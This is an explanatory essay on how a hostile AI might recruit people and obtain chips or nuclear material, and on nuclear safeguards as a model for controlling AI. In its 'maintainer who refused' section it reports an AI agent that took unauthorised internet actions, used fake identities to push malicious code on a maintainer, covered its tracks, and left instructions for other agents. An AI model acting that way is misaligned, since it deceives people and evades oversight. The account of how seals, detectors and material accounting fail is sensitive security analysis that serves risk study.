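The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It typically sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. An AI recruiting people could therefore use false claims to persuade them.

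In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

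These experiments are good evidence that an AI can change what strangers think or get a small favour from them in a single conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit accomplices. The participants were paid to take part, and any money they gave came from a bonus they had just received and went to a respected charity. They didn't have to break the law, take a personal risk or keep a secret. Nobody has shown that the AI's advantage over people carries over to requests that involve those things. If it were also three times as good as a person at recruiting helpers, it might persuade three people in 1,000 instead of one. With one effective report per 1,000 approaches, its chance of finding a helper before such a report would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

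The fading of an AI's influence also matters less for an errand than for a job that takes years. The AI could renew its influence by talking to a helper every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations maintain the effect.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person into helping it, without anyone asking it to. AISI was testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

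In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer has to approve each change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.

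The maintainer's approval worked as a safeguard because the maintainer could inspect the code and reject it without any obvious penalty. It also helped that checking strangers' proposals is a normal part of a maintainer's job. A warehouse worker who packs a box has no comparable reason to ask what it is for.

The agent also tried to bypass human judgement. It sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious software. If a maintainer lets an AI program review changes, an attacker may only have to fool the program. The agent also left messages inviting other agents to work with it, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

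An AISI security system, not the maintainer, exposed the wider activity on 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents open internet access, turned off filters that normally block hacking, and not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how often AI systems would do this in normal use. But it does show that a current model can come up with a plan to deceive a person when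 its task seems to require one, and may keep trying after an objection.

### Websites for hiring people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent able to hire people online would gain their physical abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects or meeting someone in person. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was designed for this and lets software post tasks, search for workers and pay them. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

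That figure counts everyone who has signed up, whether or not they have done any work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 task listings visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, although a person could have been directing it. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found similar results on 31 May. Of the 779 task listings that remained after advertisements and other irrelevant posts were removed, more than half had already been cancelled, and only 72 labelled the customer as an agent or bot. One competing site had a single listing and another had none. The labels are also unreliable, since Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled the customer as human on almost every listing, including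 all those posted by software.

Neither study confirms that anyone completed a physical job for an AI acting on its own initiative. A WIRED reporter, Reece Rogers, offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

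There seem to be plenty of willing people but too few AI customers. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for the 303 listings, with a median price of $25 per worker. Some of the tasks were dubious, such as opening accounts for someone else or standing in for another person. People could apply without knowing who wanted the work done or why.

Screening could make such a site much less useful to a hostile AI. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting suspicious tasks, which flagged 52 of the listings with only one mistake. But they wrote the rules after studying those same listings. An AI might evade the rules by dividing a dangerous project into harmless errands, and it could also use ordinary job sites and courier companies.

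### Errands, jobs and specialist work

Andon Labs, an AI company, has tested whether an AI can keep people working for longer. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised on ordinary job sites, interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off and hired two full-time employees. When one applicant asked about the camera, Luna said it was an AI and had no face, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

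Luna's employees knew that an AI was managing them and took the jobs anyway. But Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay and legal protection, so they were trusting a company as well as an AI. A hostile AI could imitate this arrangement if it had one human ally to register a business, as Karnofsky suggested. The employees would not need to know more about the business's purpose than most employees do. Tax offices, banks and inspectors could still notice something odd for as long as the business existed.

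Specialist work is harder to buy than simple errands. Millions of people could deliver a parcel for an AI without understanding its plan, but far fewer could grow a dangerous virus, and they are harder to fool. The Debrief reports that a small group of scientists has offered specialised skills on RentAHuman, but an advertisement does not show that any of them would accept a dangerous job or complete it. Work that takes a team years to learn would be even harder to buy, because the AI would have to keep the team together and replace anyone who left.

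An AI might avoid recruiting specialists by using organisations that already employ them. To get more chips, for example, it would not have to persuade any engineers at TSMC, who already make chips to fill customers' orders. If the AI bought the chips through an ordinary company, the engineers would have no reason to refuse the work unless somebody told them who the real customer was.

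## How nuclear material is guarded and counted

An AI might get chips through an ordinary company, but it could not get the fissile material for a nuclear bomb that way. Fissile material is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Making it takes reactors or enrichment plants, which only governments and a few licensed companies run. The difficulty of getting this material has limited who can build a bomb far more than the difficulty of designing one.

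### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, set out to learn whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. Analysts at the time worried about an "Nth country", the unknown next state to acquire nuclear weapons. Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished physics doctorates, to play that country's scientists, and added a third young physicist, Robert Selden, in 1965. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published what the government has released about the project.

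The three could use only unclassified publications and some technical support, including the laboratory's computers. Managers kept them apart from Livermore's weapons designers. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions would not give anything away. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a detailed design for a plutonium bomb. Nobody built it, but the three later learned that it would probably have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb.

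Three physicists could design such a weapon, but according to the project's reports, the main expense would be producing the plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people.

The experiment is limited evidence that design is easy. James Frank, the veteran designer who oversaw it, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. A team building the bomb would have needed practical skill with explosives and electronics, some of it hard to put into writing. Even so, the National Security Archive regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

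An AI that could design a bomb would therefore be supplying the part that three beginners managed with a library in the 1960s.

### Few sites and many barriers

Most nuclear material is no use for a bomb. *Fissile Materials Security in Civilian Facilities* (Lamb and Peteru, 2019) explains that a weapon requires plutonium-239 or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Fuel for most power stations contains only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, so a thief would have to enrich it further. Guards can therefore concentrate on the much smaller stocks that are ready for use in a weapon.

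Having fewer of these stocks also makes them easier to protect. At four international summits between 2010 and 2016, governments agreed to move highly enriched uranium to safer places, dilute it, or convert the research reactors that used it to run on less enriched fuel. Lamb and Peteru found that progress had largely stalled by 2019. Governments had already dealt with the easy sites, and much of what remained belonged to states powerful enough to resist pressure or to owners who saw no commercial reason to change.

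At the sites that remain, the strictest rules apply to anyone holding at least 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Operators surround the material with several independent barriers, an approach called defence in depth. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes the three functions of this approach as detection, delay and response. Cameras and sensors detect intruders, and fences and locked doors delay them until armed guards arrive.

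If a thief had a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of four barriers, and the barriers failed independently, the chance of getting past all four would be 1 in 625 (0.2⁴). But a guard who ignores the alarms can make all four fail at once.

### Protection from thieves and from governments

Each government is responsible for protecting its nuclear material from thieves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to find out whether a government is secretly taking material from its own civilian plants to make weapons. An AI working through hired thieves would have to get past the state's guards. An AI that had gained control of a government would command the guards but would have to deceive the IAEA.

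The IAEA sets its detection goals in "significant quantities", the amounts from which it assumes someone could make a bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of this much within a month if the material is ready for use, and within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel. For uranium that would need further enrichment, the goal is to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year.

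These goals are based on the idea that a warning lets other governments put pressure on the offender before it finishes a weapon. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, points out that this doesn't work against terrorists, who are immune to political pressure and may be impossible to find. The same would be true of an AI with no territory or population of its own. Lyman adds that the IAEA has no formal authority over theft by terrorists, although records of nuclear material good enough to catch a cheating government would also help a plant's managers catch a thief.

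Inspectors can be more confident about the material a government has declared than about the absence of secret plants. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives them wider powers to look for such plants. In figures from the early 2020s reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 60, it was still evaluating whether anything was hidden and could vouch only for the declared material. It could also vouch only for declared material in 45 countries that had no Additional Protocol in force. Safeguards do not cover the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, which only the government's own security protects from theft.

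### The material balance

A plant checks for missing material in much the same way that a shop checks its stock. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the amount the books imply should be there minus the amount staff actually measure:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If staff measure 580 kg, the MUF is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

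That does not mean anyone has stolen 20 kg. Staff cannot count plutonium item by item, because much of it is dissolved in liquid, stuck to equipment or mixed with waste. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* notes that inputs and outputs never balance exactly in processes handling large amounts. The British operator BNFL once answered public alarm about its figures by comparing them to those of the gold industry, which never recovers exactly the amount it estimates is in the ore. According to edie, an environmental news service, BNFL explained that its accounts showed losses in some years and gains in others. Theft cannot explain a gain, so the gains show that the measurements contain errors.

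Even a small percentage error in measurement is a large amount of plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurement error is 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone could easily produce a shortfall of 20 kg.

Managers therefore have to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an investigation. If they accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, they should set the alarm at about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A real loss would have to be twice as large to have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off. The general formula is

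E = 3.29 × s × A,

where E is the smallest loss the accounts can reliably detect, s is the measurement error as a fraction and A is the amount handled between counts. For this plant E is 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant designed to separate plutonium from used fuel. According to Lyman, he got 246 kg. Lyman also found that the IAEA's expected error for such plants was still 1 per cent in 2001. Lyman is a critic of plutonium separation, but the arithmetic does not depend on his views. Better instruments would lower the threshold in proportion to the measurement error, so an error of 0.1 per cent would lower it to 26 kg, which is still three significant quantities.

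Counting more often helps much more, because less plutonium passes through between counts.

| Time between counts | Plutonium handled | Error at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

The weekly count would meet the IAEA's goal for detecting a sudden theft of 8 kg. But Lyman reports that a full count at a large plant takes about a week, including time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that counted every week would have no time to operate. Operators instead use instruments to estimate how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. The table leaves out the errors in these estimates. A slow theft is harder to detect than a sudden one, because the loss in any one period can be smaller than the measurement error.

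### Plutonium that went missing

At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of sealed work cabinets from soon after the plant opened in 1988. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut the cabinets open, but the operator resisted until an outside campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million. In November 1996, the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

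The most worrying case is a leak at BNFL's Thorp plant, on the Sellafield site in northern England. In February 2005, after an audit showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, BNFL described Thorp's statistical controls as the most advanced in the world. By then, a pipe inside Thorp had been leaking for months. In all, 83 cubic metres of liquid escaped, containing about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium. BNFL's accountants found the leak before the safety staff did, but only eight months after it began. Lyman points out that the plant was supposed to be tracking its plutonium almost in real time, and that European inspectors with their own access to the data do not appear to have raised the alarm either.

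The United States has larger gaps in its own records. In 1996 the Department of Energy listed 2.8 tons of plutonium as unaccounted for, a figure it later cut to 2.4 tons after finding some while closing old buildings. Another report listed 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium as unaccounted for. In *Beyond Crises*, the Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn judges it very likely that the material either went into waste or never existed because the government had overestimated its production. But he thinks the accounting was too poor for anyone ever to be sure.

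A large MUF is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a small one is weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Plants need other safeguards that do not depend on measuring every gram. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors can assume that its contents have not changed since they last measured them. Cameras can show whether someone moved a container between visits. Inspectors also take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's books, because a government hiding a diversion could falsify the books. An AI with access to the plant's computers could do the same, but it could not change a sample that an inspector had already collected.

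Around 2021, the IAEA had about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, roughly one for every five sites. Inspectors cannot be at every site at once, so they rely heavily on seals and cameras. They checked about 27,900 seals that year.

Those devices are less reliable than they look. One study tested 120 types of seal in common use and found ways to defeat every one, in about five minutes on average, that the usual inspection would not detect. In another test, an expert from Livermore got a radioactive sample past an exit detector three times out of five, although the detector's manufacturer had been confident it would catch the sample. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes both cases, along with other security failures at nuclear plants, banks, armies and intelligence agencies.

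Bunn also visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, to leave a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, a building next door released radiation that set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off that day. Everyone who worked there knew this, so an employee, unlike a thief from outside, could have planned a theft for a Thursday, when only the Russian detector was on.

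### Podolsk

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium, which is suitable for weapons, from the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow. Bunn and Sagan describe him as a trusted employee who had worked there for many years. He was an insider, someone who misuses authorised access, and the fences and guards were built mainly to stop people without such access.

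Smirnov's uranium contained about 1.35 kg of uranium-235, so he would have needed to steal that much 18 or 19 times to reach a significant quantity, the IAEA's figure for a bomb. But losses this small are hard to find in the accounts. At a plant handling 150 kg of uranium a year with a 1 per cent error, a loss of 1.5 kg would fall within the normal uncertainty. A buyer could also combine material from several thieves who each took too little to raise suspicion.

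Every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved insiders, according to Bunn and Sagan. They suspect that insiders also carried out the other known thefts, because nobody at the plants had noticed that anything was missing.

### Y-12

In 2012 three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, which now stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They crossed four fences and set off several alarms, then spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building and pouring blood on it before anyone came.

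A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn but assumed it was construction work.

Each guard who ignored an alarm probably guessed sensibly, because nearly every alarm was false. Stanislav Petrov made a similar guess about his missile warning and was right. At Y-12, the habit of ignoring alarms made several expensive barriers almost useless. The protesters did not get into the building or take any uranium, and thieves would still have faced its walls and the armed guards inside.

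Managers also had reason to doubt their own tests. In 2004 government investigators reported that the company guarding Y-12 had been cheating for years in mock attacks. Its managers told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. The company received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses, which gave the guards a reason to raise the score even if security didn't improve.

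### What vetting misses

Employers check nuclear workers' backgrounds and then keep watching for signs of trouble. This excludes some dangerous people, but Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that anyone who passes is safe. In many thefts at other guarded facilities, the employees involved showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired.

Colleagues may also fail to report obvious warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to some areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. None of them appears to have reported him, although the rules required it. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or colleagues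 beforehand, but their employers had taken no notice.

No background check can stop an honest employee from giving in to threats. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves got around this two-person rule by holding both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

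Most security systems at nuclear sites are designed to stop only one insider. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of insider thefts. In 1998 a group of employees at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. Adding guards does not necessarily help, because guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in the same database.

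Bunn and Sagan recommend protecting material even from employees whom managers trust completely. They want managers to hire people who think like hackers to look for weaknesses, test defences as realistically as possible, and abolish pointless rules that teach staff to ignore the useful ones. They also recommend treating staff well and acting on complaints, since angry employees are more likely to become a threat and less likely to report one.

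### Thefts in quiet times

Political crises seem to be the most dangerous time for nuclear security. During one, Soviet troops used cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway and scare off a crowd, so that they could fly nuclear weapons away before armed gangs arrived. When French generals revolted in Algeria in 1961, it was unclear which side the people in charge of a test bomb would support, and someone drove its core across the desert in a small Citroën.

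Nobody stole a weapon in either crisis. Bunn argues that known thefts have involved nuclear material, not finished weapons, and have occurred outside periods of political turmoil. The claim about timing depends on what counts as turmoil, because Smirnov's theft took place the year after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia's economy was in crisis. But Smirnov still had his job and used his ordinary access, rather than raiding a site whose guards had fled.

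Bunn blames complacency for most of the weakness. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States imposed no security rules on private companies holding weapons material, because it assumed that they would protect anything so valuable. But the companies stood to lose only the price of the uranium, which was far less than the harm to society if a bomb's worth were stolen. Investigators photographed 48 kg of highly enriched uranium waiting unguarded on a trolley at an airport. At NUMEC, a Pennsylvania company, hundreds of kilograms seemed to be missing. Bunn thinks the balance of evidence suggests that senior managers, who were in charge of security, stole it for Israel.

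The government tightened its rules after the losses at NUMEC and another plant, after terrorists attacked the 1972 Munich Olympics, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each time, many companies and site managers objected that the existing measures were enough. Standards tended to slip between these reforms. Governments do not have to wait for a disaster to improve security, since investigations and realistic tests sometimes brought improvements without one.

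The IAEA listed 18 cases between 1993 and 2007 in which governments confirmed the theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Three were accidental losses, and five of the other 15 involved less than a gram. The largest were 2.97 kg in St Petersburg and 2.73 kg in Prague, both in 1994, and 1.7 kg in Moscow in 1995. The highly enriched uranium on the list totals less than 8 kg, about a third of what the IAEA assumes a bomb requires. The list omits Smirnov's theft, and Bunn reports that the US government privately regards a significant number of other cases as confirmed.

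The IAEA stopped publishing updates to this list after 2008, so the public can no longer track the number of cases involving weapons material in the same way. Thefts may have continued. Georgia seized about 18 grams of highly enriched uranium in 2010, and in 2011 Moldova arrested six people who reportedly had 4.4 grams and claimed they could get 9 kg. Smugglers often exaggerate what they can supply, but they may also have more than they are carrying when caught.

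### What AI changes

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together to discuss how a criminal or terrorist might use AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, paid for the meetings and helped to run them. The two organisations' published conclusions agree closely, but they are not independent findings because they come from the same discussions. They also rest on expert judgement, without an experiment comparable to the laboratory trial with novices.

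*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) covers two possible disasters, the theft of enough material for a crude bomb and sabotage that releases radiation beyond the site. Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and carrying it out, and they expect AI to help most with the first two. Regulators, courts and planning authorities have published far more about nuclear sites than most criminals could read or understand. An AI could search it all and draw conclusions that no single document reveals. Some participants doubted how new this was, because older software can also sift large amounts of data.

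AI would help less with carrying out the attack. It could write malicious software or falsify data to mislead staff, but Lackner and Kara think an attacker would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk sites. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says AI could accelerate existing threats, and argues that physical barriers and mature security give the nuclear field an advantage over biology and computer security.

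Insiders matter because they have physical access, and both organisations are concerned that AI could help to recruit or deceive them. A program could study what employees post online and write each of them a convincing message. A worker who thinks the message comes from a supervisor might reveal useful information without meaning harm. Insiders can also act without being recruited, as Smirnov did, and vetting did not stop him.

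Sabotage could be easier than theft because the attacker does not have to get anything out of the building, which also means that seals and material accounts provide no protection. In 1982 an insider set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg power station before it contained any fuel. He wanted to cause alarm rather than spread radiation, but he had reached the reactor. Someone who damaged safety systems at a working reactor could cause a serious release of radiation, although this would be a regional disaster and much less deadly than a nuclear war.

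These conclusions concern people who use AI, and the Vienna project excluded weaknesses in AI systems that nuclear plants install. An AI acting alone would still need someone inside the fence, or a robot that guards would allow through. If it got the material out, it would need people with the skill and equipment to make a weapon. The authorities would have great difficulty stopping it at that stage. Bunn and Sagan compare the search for stolen material to looking for a needle in a haystack. One precaution is to store and ship material in forms that need chemical processing before use in a bomb, so that a thief would need skilled help with that step too.

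The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the defences at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do. The reasoning is sound, although the conclusion is convenient for AI companies because it leaves most of the work to others. Secrecy prevents developers from learning enough about particular sites to test their models properly, and users can remove the safeguards from models they can download. Lackner and Kara also conclude that the burden will fall disproportionately on the nuclear side.

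They recommend better training against insider threats, stronger computer security and tighter control of information about nuclear sites. But governments publish many documents about these sites so that residents can judge whether a nearby plant is safe. Removing the documents would immediately deprive the public of that information, and an AI might already have copies.

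## What the nuclear example offers for controlling AI

Scarcity alone did not keep fissile material safe. In the 1950s and 1960s it was as hard to make as it is now, yet some American companies guarded it carelessly. Security improved when governments set rules for guards and record-keeping, and tested whether companies followed them. This suggests that a scarce input gives governments a chance to control a technology such as AI, but they still have to build institutions to control it.

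Those institutions also depended on nuclear material being scarce. The IAEA's inspectors are already thinly spread, and could not do their job if every workshop held plutonium. It is hard to tell how much the guards and inspectors achieved. No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb, but this may be partly because few groups have seriously tried to make one.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Many researchers have looked to nuclear history for help with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this and sorts them into four problem areas.

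When scientists knew a nuclear bomb was possible but nobody had built one, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research secret. He had limited success at best, and Soviet spies later got into the American bomb project. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrecy would not give them enough of a lead to finish that work.

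Another group deals with rivalry between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They suggest that governments could deter each other from racing to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage such projects.

Work on international agreements often discusses an "IAEA for AI", but most of it stresses that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one if governments focused on chips and developed inspection methods early.

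The remaining works are about safety rules within one country. Nuclear regulators expect operators to show that a plant is safe enough before they run it, and several researchers want AI developers to do the same.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It provides concepts for thinking about conflict and examples of past mistakes, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage could fail for the same reason.

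Her selection probably favours the comparison between nuclear technology and AI, because she left out works that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or recommend anything for AI. That would exclude many short dismissals of the comparison. The review is a good guide to how researchers use nuclear history, but it does not test whether any of their proposals would work.

### Four things governments might control

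Nuclear controls work because every bomb requires fissile material, which is scarce and which few people control. The table compares this chokepoint with four inputs that governments might control to limit harm from AI.

| Input | Scarce? | Detectable? | Countable? | Hard to copy? | Needed by every route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, unless well shielded | By weight, with errors | Yes | Yes, for a nuclear bomb |
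| Advanced AI chips | Partly, with few makers but a large output | Large data centres are, single chips hardly | Yes, one at a time | Yes | For training the largest models, but not for running many smaller ones |
| Model weights | Only while secret | Hardly | No | No | No, because another model may do |
| Synthetic DNA | No | Yes, when someone orders it | Orders are, later copies are not | No | No |
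| Capable robots | For now | Yes | Yes | The machines are, their software is not | No, because people and simpler machines can do much of the work |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, since they don't dissolve in acid or stick to the inside of a pipe. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. An inspector who picked 60 of the 10,000 at random and looked for them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only ten chips were missing, the chance would be about 6 per cent. But chips give off no radiation, so a radiation detector at the gate would not pick up one being carried out.

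DNA is easiest to control when a customer orders it, because the customer has to send the supplier the sequence, and the supplier can check it before making anything. Once the DNA is in a laboratory, living cells can copy it cheaply.

Robots are large and visible, and their makers know how many they have sold. But controlling robots would remove only one way for an AI to get physical work done, because it could still try to hire people.

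### Why model weights are so hard to control

A theft of plutonium may eventually show up in the accounts because less material remains. Counting files would not reveal the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because a thief can copy them and leave the original intact. The developer would have to notice the copying itself.

Publishing a model's weights makes control harder still. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little more. When they wrote, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download. Nuclear technology has no close parallel, because someone with a published bomb design still has to obtain plutonium. Someone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

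Controls on weights therefore have to work before anyone releases or steals the weights. A developer can limit how many employees have access, restrict how much data can leave its computers, and require several people to approve publication, but these measures would not affect copies that others already have.

### Export rules for chips

The United States controls advanced chips mainly through export licences. Before November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre somewhere else.

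On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. It was due to take effect on publication three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

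The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. It also covers chips already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator must get permission if it later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit. The data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre refuses to share this information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

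Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because the Commerce Department considers smuggling through these countries unusually likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. American companies in these five countries are exempt if they report every month.

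Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared three bills in early December to go into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips they send abroad. None was law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

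### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, as drafted, offers several ways to check where chips are, including inspections, written declarations by companies and signals from the chips themselves. One way to use signals is to have a trusted server send a message to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the message and getting the answer. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves nothing, because network traffic could also have delayed it. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer closer to the server could answer for it.

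The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to this group, but Representative Bill Foster said the company's staff had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require one group of cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report the location of their chips. This largely answers the claim that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show whether a determined smuggler could defeat it.

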